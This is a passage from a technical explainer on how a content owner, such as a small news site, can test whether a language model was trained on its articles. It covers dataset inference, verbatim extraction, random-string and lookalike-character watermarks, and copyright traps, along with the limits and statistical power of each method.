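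Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the first Harry Potter book. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, with "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" equally likely, and a developer removed every excerpt of the book from its training data. The model would still tend to have a lower loss on the real text than on a copy with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter", because it trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The random choice doesn't prevent this, because only the chosen name spread across the web after publication.

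A fair comparison would require changing the name everywhere it appears on the web, adjusting everything else the book influenced, and retraining the model. The same problem affects a news site whenever others quote its reporting, because those quotations stay in D₀. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a model could have learned to summarise books from pages about them, in response to a lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise theirs.

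### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tries to make up for the weak signal in each text by pooling membership scores over a whole collection and comparing them with scores on unseen text. In the version by Maini and colleagues, a neutral arbiter with grey-box access would proceed as follows:

1. The editor supplies the published articles and a comparison set of similar texts that nobody outside the newsroom has seen. The arbiter splits each set into two parts, A and B.
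2. The arbiter calculates many membership scores for every text in the A parts. Maini and colleagues used 52, including the loss, the loss relative to how far a file-compression program can shrink the text, and the change in loss after small edits.
3. A linear regression finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the published articles from the comparison texts in the A parts.
4. The arbiter applies those weights to the B parts, which gives one number per text, and uses a t-test to check whether the published articles look more like training data on average.

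Maini and colleagues repeat this with ten random splits and combine the p-values. They need the regression because no single score works on every kind of text. Scores based on small edits had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers and 0.32 on medical abstracts. But the regression will use any difference between the two sets, whether it comes from the model's training or from the writing itself. The p-value is therefore valid only if the two sets are identically distributed, as two random samples from the same source would be.

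Maini and colleagues tested the method where this condition was close to true. They used 20 subsets of the Pile, Pythia's training data, ranging from legal opinions to computer code. The Pile's creators had held out some text from each subset. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts per subset, the p-value for the largest Pythia model was below 0.001 on 19 subsets and 0.01 on the other. When they compared two groups of text that the model had not trained on, the p-values ranged from 0.58 to 1, so there were no false positives at their threshold of 0.1.

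That threshold is loose for an accusation, since it allows a false-positive rate of up to 10%. The results also depended on how they handled extreme scores. Three of the six methods they tried gave at least one false positive. They could see which methods failed on Pythia because they knew what was in its training data, but an arbiter testing a commercial model could not check this.

#### False positives on one author's blog

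In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) tried dataset inference in a setting that seems almost ideal. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and divided them into three groups. They trained an existing model further on the first group, then used the test to compare the second group with the third. The model had trained on neither, but the test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

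The two groups of posts differed only slightly. A small classifier that read them without using the suspect model separated them with an AUC of 52% to 59%. Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and the classifier generally did better when they took more passages from each post. The t-test probably made this problem worse because it treats every passage as separate evidence, although 25 passages from one post share the same topic and names. A chance difference between two groups of posts can therefore look far more significant than it is.

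Real authors would usually be in a worse position than this, because their unpublished posts are not a random selection. A dishonest author could also choose unusual comparison texts to produce a low p-value.

#### Synthetic comparison texts

Zhao and colleagues propose that the arbiter generate the comparison set instead. The arbiter cuts the published articles into short passages, shuffles them and trains a second language model on some of them. That model then generates a new ending for each remaining passage, given its beginning. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated endings form the comparison set. This works better than asking a chatbot for paraphrases. A classifier could tell GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 99%, partly because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases. The AUC for the generated endings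 was 52%.

To account for the remaining difference, the arbiter trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second classifier does significantly better, Zhao and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the model was trained on the collection.

On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for the posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for those it had not. On 16 subsets of the Pile, every training set had a p-value below 0.05 and every unseen set had one above 0.05. Four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although Zhao and colleagues write that all of them were above 0.1. At the threshold Maini and colleagues used, the test would wrongly flag those four as training data.

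The second classifier could do better even if the model never trained on the articles. A model's loss on a text depends partly on how the text is written, so the membership scores can reflect differences in style that a small text classifier misses. Synthetic endings do not solve the Harry Potter problem either, because a model that has trained on quotations from an article may have a lower loss on the real ending than on the invented one.

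#### How the methods perform outside the laboratory

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested whether both forms of dataset inference and a method called CoDeC could detect if a model had trained on a particular dataset, usually a benchmark. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 evaluations (60%) were correct. The other 134 include missed cases, false accusations and uncertain results, which matter very differently to someone deciding whether to sue.

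The original form of dataset inference did well when it had an unseen, identically distributed comparison set. On four subsets of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, it was right in 28 of 32 evaluations. In the other four, it failed to detect that the collection had been used in training.

Dataset inference failed when the comparison set only seemed suitable. The creators of a benchmark often divide it into a training part and a test part, and an auditor might assume that the two are alike. Zarzecki and colleagues examined OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclosed that they had trained it on the training part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on the benchmarks MMLU and DROP. Dataset inference correctly detected GSM8K in all three sizes of the model, but it also falsely reported training on MMLU and DROP in all three, probably because the two parts of each benchmark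 differ in difficulty, style or construction. On a commercial model, an auditor could not have told the correct results from the false ones.

The synthetic form was right in only 12 of 32 evaluations when Zarzecki and colleagues limited it to 2,000 documents per dataset. A classifier could separate the generated text from the real text with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9. With comparison texts that Zhao and colleagues had generated using much more data, the synthetic form was right in 23 of 32 evaluations, with no false accusations and nine missed cases. Zarzecki and colleagues attribute the improvement to the amount of data, but they had also generated longer endings than Zhao and colleagues recommend, which may explain part of the difference. The news site has only 300 articles, so its editor would probably struggle to train a good enough generator.

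Calculating a CoDeC score doesn't require a comparison set. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence in each text, first on its own and then after showing the model another text from the same dataset. The added text usually raises the model's confidence if it hasn't trained on the dataset. If it has, the added text helps little and may interfere with what the model has memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts for which confidence falls.

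These scores separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, but the unseen datasets all appeared after the models' cutoff dates, so they also differed in age and kind. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on closely related text can have the same effect. In one experiment, training a model on some MMLU questions also produced high scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zarzecki and colleagues found nearly identical scores for the training and test parts of the same datasets. A high score for the news site might therefore mean only that the model had trained on similar journalism.

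*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, which needs only generated text from the model, but it too relies on held-out texts for calibration.

### Verbatim extraction

The editor can do without comparison texts if the model reproduces a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. Let P be the set of prompts that the editor tries and U the set of plausible outputs, meaning all the continuations that might reasonably follow those prompts. If the model's most likely output is the editor's exact passage, that passage has ranked first in U. Zhang and colleagues give the approximate bound

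FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long and each token has only two plausible choices. That gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. If the editor tried 1,000 prompts, the bound would be about one in a trillion.

The bound assumes that all the outputs in U were about equally likely beforehand. There was no random draw to guarantee this, and it is sometimes false. After "1 2 3 4", the continuation "5 6 7 8" is far more likely than any other, and a prompt that contains the passage may lead the model to repeat it. Extraction is therefore convincing only when the prompt is short, reveals little of the passage, and could lead to many different continuations. Nobody can count U exactly, but for a long passage of original prose it is so large that its exact size hardly matters.

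Even then, extraction does not show which copy the developer used. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did the retraining that an outsider cannot do. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of the sequences.

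For every remaining sequence that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found near-copies in the training data that the deletion had missed, so the models had not produced the text independently. When they deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the proportion fell to about 1%, and more of the remaining sequences were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model could therefore recite one of the news site's articles after training only on slightly altered reposts, which would remain in D₀. The recitation would still be strong evidence that the article's text had reached the model somehow.

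Extraction also works for relatively few texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from a collection known to have been in the training data of several models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. This is a demanding standard, because even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

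By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues could extract nearly the whole book by starting with its first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting four whole books nearly verbatim from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two books still under copyright in the United States.

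Models memorise repeated text best, so extraction is most likely to succeed with works that many other people have copied and quoted. Those copies also make it hardest to show that the developer took the text from its owner. A model will probably never reproduce an article that appeared once on a small news site, although if it did, the text could have come from few other places.

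## Random strings and lookalike characters as markers

The editor can avoid these problems by adding a randomly drawn marker to the next 300 articles before publishing them. The test will have power only if the model memorises the marker well enough that its loss on the marker stands out from its losses on the controls. Wei and colleagues measured this for two data watermarks. One adds a string of random characters to every document, and the other replaces a random set of letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

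### How the two markers work

The random string's characters come from the first 100 entries in the tokenizer vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the string goes at the end of every document. The score is the tested model's average loss on the string's tokens only.

The second marker relies on the way computers store text. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, and some characters with different numbers look the same, such as the Latin a and the Cyrillic a. Wei and colleagues listed 28 letters that have such a lookalike, keeping only pairs that appear identical in both Arial and Consolas. Eleven are lower-case (a, c, e, g, i, j, o, p, s, x, y) and 17 are capitals (A, B, C, E, H, I, J, K, M, N, O, P, S, T, X, Y, Z). Most of the replacements are Greek or Cyrillic. They tried two ways of choosing which letters to replace:

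- In the global version, one coin toss per letter decides whether to replace it everywhere in the collection. The 28 tosses give 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible markers.
- In the per-word version, the program tosses coins separately for every different word. "Have" might then contain a Cyrillic a wherever it occurs, while "dream" keeps the Latin one. The average word has 2.5 replaceable letters, so a collection of 256 documents with about 118,000 different words involves nearly 300,000 tosses.

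Replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic lookalike leaves a word looking the same to a reader but changes how the tokenizer splits it. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "have" into a single token. With a Cyrillic a, the word becomes three tokens (h, the Cyrillic a, and ve), and if the e is also Cyrillic, it becomes four. These fragments rarely follow one another in ordinary text, so a model gives them low probabilities unless it has trained on text with the same spelling.

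For lookalikes, the score is the average loss over only the last 512 tokens of the collection, which reduces computation. With 999 controls, the editor still has to compute losses on about 512,000 tokens, compared with roughly 20,000 for a 20-character string.

### Why repetition and length both help

Wei and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters on the first 100 million tokens of the Pile. They trained each model for one pass over the shuffled text, so copies of the string appeared at scattered points in training. The marker became stronger as more documents contained it, but gained little beyond about 200 documents.

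Repeating the published string in the training data lowers the finished model's loss on it. A model partly forgets a random string between the batches that contain it, and more copies leave less time for forgetting. The controls never occur in training, so their losses hardly change. Since a loss cannot fall below zero, extra copies stop helping once the model already predicts the string well.

Length affects the spread of the controls. The loss on a random string is an average over its tokens, some of which happen to be easier to predict than others. In a longer string, these differences cancel out more fully. If the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√n. When training lowers the average loss on the published string by d, its z-score is therefore about

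z = −d√n / σ

If d is 1 and σ is 1.5, a string of 20 tokens has a z-score of about −3, and one of 80 tokens has a z-score of about −6. Real token losses are not fully independent, but Wei and colleagues found the same pattern: once enough documents contained the marker, its length determined how strong it could become. A longer string can therefore have a lower loss than every control even when the model has memorised it less well.

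Strings made of rarer tokens were also easier to detect, perhaps because a surprising token changes the model more during training. The editor would find this hard to exploit because it requires guessing the tokenizer of a model that may not exist yet.

The per-word lookalike marker was stronger than the global one. On 256 documents, it was nearly as strong as a random string of 20 characters.

### Interference between owners

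Wei and colleagues also trained models on several collections of 256 documents, marking each collection with a different seed to simulate several owners using the same method. The random strings hardly affected one another, but each lookalike marker became weaker as the number of owners grew.

This happens because a word with two replaceable letters has only four possible spellings. If one owner marks a collection, the model is trained on one of the four spellings and not the others. Once several owners have marked theirs, most of the spellings occur somewhere in the training data, and the losses on the controls fall towards the loss on the published text. There are so many possible random strings that memorising a few does not noticeably change the loss on the rest.

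Interference from other owners' marks reduces the test's power but does not add false positives, because a model trained only on those owners' marked texts is still independent of the editor's seed. But lookalike characters would gradually stop working as markers if many sites adopted them.

### Larger models and more data

When 256 documents in a 100-million-token training set contain a marker, it occurs once every 390,000 tokens, far more often than a small site's marker would in a commercial training set. Wei and colleagues therefore put an 80-character string in the same number of documents and increased the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on the string rose as the data grew, and the marker became harder to detect. In a 410-million-parameter model, the loss stayed roughly constant. Lookalike characters showed broadly similar trends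 but were generally weaker.

To study a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. Its training covered 341 billion tokens once and repeated 25 billion of them. They could not add a marker to a finished model's training data, so they looked for random-looking strings already in the data. It included StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where programmers often post hashes. A hash is usually written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, and it looks like a random sequence of those 16 characters.

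For each of three kinds of hash, they took the 50 strings that occurred most often on StackExchange and removed those that were probably not hashes, such as rows of zeros. They then counted how often each hash occurred in BLOOM's training data and compared the model's loss on it with the losses on random strings of the same length.

Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times reliably had z-scores below −2. One 128-character SHA-512 hash had a z-score below −10 with only 12 occurrences, while 32-character MD5 hashes gave strong results only when they occurred more than 100 times. Two SHA-512 hashes had weak scores despite many occurrences, because most of the copies were in the same document and so reached the model in fewer batches. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM had memorised only the most frequent hashes.

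#### Why these hashes are weaker evidence than a planted string

A planted string should appear only on the owner's pages and copies of them, whereas a frequent hash has been posted by many people. The MD5 hash of an empty file, for example, is the same on every computer and appears in error messages and code across the web. A low loss on it would therefore not show that the model trained on StackExchange.

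An accuser who looks for hashes after a model's release can also choose the ones with the lowest loss. If a model had trained on none of 150 hashes, about three would have z-scores below −2 by chance, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Wei and colleagues did not choose hashes by their loss, but they tested only hashes they knew were in the training data. Their study therefore estimates the test's power but does not measure false positives.

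Even as an estimate of power, the figure of 90 is rough, because nobody assigned the numbers of copies at random and the frequent hashes may have differed from the others in ways that affected memorisation. The study does show that a large model can memorise a random-looking string from about a hundred copies scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Tests on newer models

In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) rely less on popular hashes by pooling 100 random-looking strings from a dataset, including hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. For each string, they generate 127 new ones of the same kind and rank the original among them using a combination of membership scores. They then test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly, as they should be if the model never trained on the strings.

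They tried this on three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters and on OLMo-7B. The p-values were at most 0.0031 for datasets a model had trained on and at least 0.066 for datasets it had not. Single strings were much weaker evidence. On the largest Pythia model, the loss separated real strings from generated ones with an AUC of 0.72 for GitHub code and 0.50 for StackExchange. On OLMo-7B, no score had an AUC above 0.52 for any dataset. The p-values for OLMo therefore depend heavily on the classifier that combines the scores, and they are approximate because the classifiers for different groups of strings were trained on overlapping data.

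This method could help some owners who published without a marker. A software forum probably has enough hashes on its old pages, and a news site might have shortened links. But the controls have to match the originals exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated controls with the wrong mix of uppercase and lowercase letters, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴ for strings that the model had never trained on.

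They also trained a small Pythia model further on 100 planted strings of letters and 100 of hexadecimal digits, all 32 characters long. The letter strings gave stronger results. Their reported p-value, below 10⁻³⁰⁰, cannot be taken literally, because even if each of the 100 strings ranked first among 128, the probability of that by chance would be about 2 × 10⁻²¹¹.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens. They planted sequences made of random tokens, rare tokens, or tokens chosen with the help of a model. The model memorised the rare-token sequences best and the random ones least. Increasing the number of copies of a rare-token sequence from one to 16 doubled the measured leakage.

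Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent evidence on repetition with *Hubble*, a set of open models built to study memorisation. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, which removes the main weakness of the BLOOM study. The inserted texts were book passages, biographies and test questions. None was a bare random string, although some biographies contained a random identifier. The table gives the AUC of the loss for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

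| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A random string might need fewer copies than a book passage, because its controls vary less than passages do. Other results from the same project show that the number of copies needed also depends on the model and how it was trained. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised the same insertions less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, and they needed fewer copies than models with 1 billion parameters. When the insertions occurred only in the first quarter of training, a small model had forgotten them by the end.

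### What a developer can remove

All these experiments kept the marker in the training data, but a developer may remove it deliberately or by accident. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that two standard filters for duplicated text missed ten copies of a 10-character random string, but a filter designed to catch watermarks caught them. One of the standard filters looks for shared passages of 50 tokens, so it could remove an 80-character string.

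Lookalikes are harder to notice but easy to undo. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* that they survive copying and pasting and, for the most part, the routine procedures that standardise Unicode text. But a developer could remove most of the marker by applying the Unicode standard's table for catching fake web addresses, which maps lookalikes to a common form, to the training data. Simpler cleaning can destroy it too. Cui and colleagues deleted all non-English characters before their experiment, which would turn a marked "have" into "hve".

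Lookalikes can also cause problems for the site itself. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) warns that markers of both kinds can interfere with search engines, and a search for "dream" could well miss an article that spells the word with a Cyrillic a. Lookalikes can also damage models. In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) further trained LLaMA-1 7B on books marked with lookalikes, and its perplexity on other books rose about 200,000-fold. Every book in that training set was marked, so 300 marked articles in a pretraining set would do far less harm. The method is also harder to use in some languages, since Nemecek and colleagues found few usable lookalikes for scripts such as Khmer and Burmese.

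### Marking the 300 articles

A random string is the better choice for the news site. It leaves the articles' wording and spelling intact, takes less computation to test, and still works if other sites use random strings too. One copy on each page would give 300 copies. That is more than the 90 occurrences needed in BLOOM, and more than the 200 documents after which the gains levelled off in the small models.

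But both figures come from much smaller training sets than developers now use. Wei, Godbole and colleagues report that Llama 3, a family of models from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. In a set of that size, the editor's 300 copies would occur once every 50 billion tokens, while a hash with 90 occurrences in BLOOM's data occurred once every 3.8 billion. If only relative frequency mattered, 300 copies in 15 trillion tokens would equal 10 copies in the 500 billion tokens of the Hubble experiment, where detection was only partly successful. Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, which may make up for some of the difference, but the editor cannot know how much. Failure to detect the string would therefore be weak evidence that the developer had not used the articles.

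The editor can improve the odds by using a string of about 40 letters instead of 20. Its controls would vary less, and a filter that looks for 50 shared tokens would still miss it. Each page should carry one copy, since more copies on the same page add little, and later articles should carry the same string so that the total keeps growing. A crawler that keeps only an article's visible text would discard a string hidden in the page's code. The editor could instead print the string below each article as if it were a reference number, but a developer could then find and delete it more easily.

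## Copyright traps written by language models

Developers often clean their training data by discarding text that looks like gibberish, so a trap made of ordinary words may be more likely to survive than a random string. Meeus and colleagues used a language model to write the traps they hid in CroissantLLM's training data. That training run covered 3 trillion tokens, far more than most experiments on markers, so its results are a better guide to what the news site's editor could expect.

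### Writing the traps and hiding them in books

Meeus and colleagues generated the traps with LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, starting from an empty prompt. Each token was drawn at random from the 50 most probable ones. They varied the temperature, which sets how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens, from 0.5 to 8. As the temperature rises, the text goes from fluent and predictable to close to nonsense. The traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long.

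They then measured each trap's perplexity under LLaMA-2 and sorted them into ten bands, from 1–11 to 91–101. They kept 50 traps for every combination of length, band and number of copies. One 100-token trap from the lowest band begins "A few days ago, I started a new exercise routine." One from the highest band begins "Founded over seventieth FAR FAR and then over the year".

The books came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain works, and were not otherwise in the training data. Each of 6,000 books received its own trap, repeated 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times at random points between words. Another 1,500 books received 100 extra copies of a passage from their own text. A further 500 books were added to the training data unchanged, and 500 were left out.

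CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for English, French and computer code, was trained on the books twice, so a trap with 1,000 copies appeared 2,000 times in training. The traps were assigned to books at random. If the traps in the books score better on average than new traps from the same generator, by more than chance would explain, training must be the cause.

### Three ways to score a trap

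Meeus and colleagues calculated three scores for every trap:

- The loss is CroissantLLM's average loss on the trap's tokens.
- Min-K% here covers the least predictable 20% of the trap's tokens.
- The ratio is CroissantLLM's loss divided by LLaMA-2's loss on the same trap.

The ratio corrects for large differences in how predictable the traps are. A trap with a perplexity of 5 has a loss of about 1.6, and one with a perplexity of 95 has a loss of about 4.6. This difference is probably far larger than any drop in loss caused by training, so a test that uses the loss alone can't easily tell a strange trap the model has memorised from an ordinary one it has never seen. LLaMA-2 did not train on the traps, so its loss shows how predictable the text is in general, and dividing by that loss removes much of the difference between traps.

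### Most traps were undetectable

Before testing the traps, Meeus and colleagues checked whether existing methods could detect the books without them. One method trains a classifier on patterns in the model's token probabilities, and the other calculates Min-K% on 100 excerpts from each book. Their AUCs were 0.513 and 0.524, close to chance, although they had reached 0.86 and 0.88 on other models. Meeus and colleagues attribute the lower scores to CroissantLLM's small size and large training set. Another reason may be that the books were randomly assigned to be included in or excluded from training, so the two groups did not differ in date or topic as the groups in WikiMIA do.

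The traps did better than this only when they were long and occurred many times. The table gives the AUC of the ratio score.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Each figure compares 500 traps from the training data with 500 new ones. With samples of that size, a random score would have an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of experiments. The results for traps of 25 and 50 tokens are therefore indistinguishable from chance up to 100 copies, and even 1,000 copies of a 25-token trap made little difference. For the longest and most frequent traps, the ratio did much better than the loss alone, which had an AUC of 0.611.

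Meeus and colleagues considered whether the model might have failed to memorize the traps because they were unrelated to the surrounding book. Their results for repeated passages from the books' own text did not support this idea. With 100 extra copies of a 50-token passage, the AUC was 0.492, about the same as guessing.

Stranger traps were easier to detect. Among 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 at low perplexity to about 0.8 at high perplexity. Each perplexity band contained only 50 traps from the training data, so its AUC could be off by about 0.1, but the upward trend was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Wei and colleagues also found that stranger strings were easier to detect when they tested strings of rare tokens. The most detectable traps were much stranger than normal passages from books, so people are more likely to notice them. Meeus and colleagues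 report that the rule-based and perplexity filters used by other developers did not affect their traps.

Three further results matter to an author who wants to use traps:

- Giving the model the 100 tokens that precede a trap in the book helped with shorter traps. For 50-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from 0.627 to 0.685. For 100-token traps it hardly changed.
- Compressing the finished model, as developers often do to make it cheaper to run, weakened the test only slightly. When Meeus and colleagues stored each of the model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 32, the AUC for the best traps fell from 0.748 to 0.697.
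- The AUC was still rising when training ended, so a developer who went through the same books more often would probably have made the traps easier to detect.

#### Why 1,000 copies had so little effect

BLOOM memorised hashes that occurred about 90 times, while CroissantLLM needed 1,000 copies of a trap. BLOOM was more than 100 times as large, which probably explains much of the difference. The placement of the copies may explain some of the rest.

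All the copies of a trap were in the same book. The average book had 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap roughly doubled its length. CroissantLLM processed text in stretches of 2,048 tokens, so each stretch would have contained about ten copies. A model can predict the later copies in a stretch by repeating the first, so those copies probably changed CroissantLLM very little. If so, the editor would need fewer copies by putting one on each of many pages. Meeus and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but they hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that the crawler software Apache Nutch collected it. Common Crawl, a large public web archive, also uses Apache Nutch.

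### What an AUC of 0.748 means for one author

An AUC summarises hundreds of traps in hundreds of books, but an author may have only one book and one trap. Such an author could pick the trap at random and rank it against controls from the same program.

Vexler (2020), in *Valid p-Values and Expectations of p-Values Revisited*, shows how to find the average p-value when the effect is real. It equals the probability that a score drawn under the null hypothesis is at least as high as one drawn under the alternative. For a trap, this is the probability that a control beats a trap from the training data, which is 1 minus the AUC. An author whose book really was in CroissantLLM's training data, with 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, would therefore get an average p-value of

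1 − 0.748 ≈ 0.25

A test with no power at all would average 0.5. A p-value of 0.25 would not persuade a judge of anything.

Several traps together would give stronger evidence. Meeus and colleagues do not calculate how many an author would need, but we can roughly estimate the number from their AUC if we assume that the scores of controls and of memorised traps each follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation.

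1. Rescale the scores so that controls have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with higher scores pointing towards training. Memorised traps then have a mean of d and the same standard deviation.
2. The difference between a memorised trap's score and a control's score has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d gives d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.748) = 1.414 × 0.668 ≈ 0.945.
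3. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a single trap has to score above 1.645. A memorised trap does so with probability 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.945), or about 24%.
4. With n independent traps, add up the scores and divide by √n. Under the null hypothesis the result still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but if the model trained on the traps, the mean is d√n. For 80% power, d√n has to exceed the threshold by 0.842.

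The number of traps needed is therefore

n = ((threshold + 0.842) / d)²

At the 5% level this is (2.487/0.945)² ≈ 6.9, so the author needs 7 traps. At the 0.1% level, where the threshold is 3.090, it is (3.932/0.945)² ≈ 17.3, so the author needs 18. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the two next-best kinds of trap.

| Kind of trap | Average p-value of one trap | Power of one trap at 5% | Traps needed for 80% power at 5% | Traps needed for 80% power at 0.1% |
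|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 1,000 copies | 0.25 | 24% | 7 | 18 |
| 100 tokens, 100 copies | 0.36 | 13% | 25 | 62 |
| 50 tokens, 1,000 copies | 0.37 | 12% | 30 | 74 |

The author would need fewer traps if all of them were strange. At an AUC of 0.8, the author would need 5 at the 5% level and 11 at the 0.1% level.

These estimates assume a normal model, which may be wrong. If a language model memorises a few traps very well and the rest hardly at all, a single trap will have more power at strict thresholds than the normal model predicts. The traps may also fail together, because a cleaning program that removes one will probably remove the others.

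The amount of extra text is a more serious obstacle. Seven traps with 1,000 copies each come to 700,000 tokens. Spreading them over the news site's 300 articles would add about 2,300 tokens to every page, probably more than the article itself. The editor could hide the text from readers, but pages of mostly hidden text would be easy to notice.

### How deduplication removes traps

Traps work through repetition, but developers try to remove repeated text from training data. This process, called deduplication, saves computation, often improves the model, and makes it less likely to memorise private information.

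Deleting documents that are nearly identical to others mostly leaves a trap intact, because two different articles that share a hidden paragraph are still different documents. *SlimPajama*, a public training dataset of 627 billion tokens, was made by removing about half of the original data in this way, yet it still contains more than 700,000 sequences that each occur at least 1,000 times, according to *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026).

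Other methods look for repeated passages inside documents. A common rule is to delete any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word elsewhere. The 50-token and 100-token traps that worked in CroissantLLM are long enough for such a filter to delete. The 25-token traps would escape it, but they were almost undetectable.

In 2024, Meeus and colleagues argued that their method would remain useful because most developers compared only whole documents when looking for duplicates. They said that searching for repeated passages took a lot of computation and could make a model worse at some tasks. But in 2026, Shilov and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, wrote that common deduplication methods would easily remove 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times.

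The outcome may depend on how a developer applies the rule. When Cui and colleagues put 25 copies of a 100-token passage into a small dataset and ran a filter of this kind once, the filter removed only about half of them. A trap that lost half of its 1,000 copies might still be detectable, but a more thorough filter would leave at most one copy.

Short markers can be filtered out too. According to *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), the makers of Dolma, another public training dataset, removed repeated paragraphs. A filter like this could delete a random string that stood in its own paragraph, so the editor would do better to put the marker inside a paragraph that differs from page to page.

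### Traps that differ slightly from copy to copy

The 2024 paper proposes getting around the 50-token rule by changing a few words in each copy of a trap, so that no two copies share a passage long enough for the filter to find. This is useful only if the model still memorises the original wording from the altered copies.

Shilov and colleagues first tested this by training CroissantLLM further on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a 100-token trap. With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. When they kept one exact copy and replaced 4 tokens in each of the other nine, the AUC fell only to 0.87. With a single copy, it was 0.59.

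The position of the changes determines whether the copies escape the filter. When Shilov and colleagues made four replacements at random positions, the longest passage shared by any two copies averaged 61 tokens, which is long enough for the filter to delete. When they spread the four replacements evenly, the longest shared passage averaged 41 tokens, and the AUC was almost the same.

#### How much a near-copy is worth

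The 2026 version of the work uses four other models and measures how many exact copies one near-copy is equivalent to. Shilov and colleagues generated 200 traps and tossed a coin for each to decide whether it would go into the training data. They put each selected trap into one book as an exact copy and nine near-copies. They then trained an existing model on the books and calculated the AUC.

Next, they repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies to find the number, ν, that gave the same AUC. The value of one near-copy is

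ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

They subtract 1 from both numbers because each set of ten already includes one exact copy. ρ is 1 if near-copies are as good as exact ones and 0 if they contribute nothing. The table shows the results with the ratio score for GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Tokens replaced in each near-copy, out of 100 | AUC | Value of one near-copy (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
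| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
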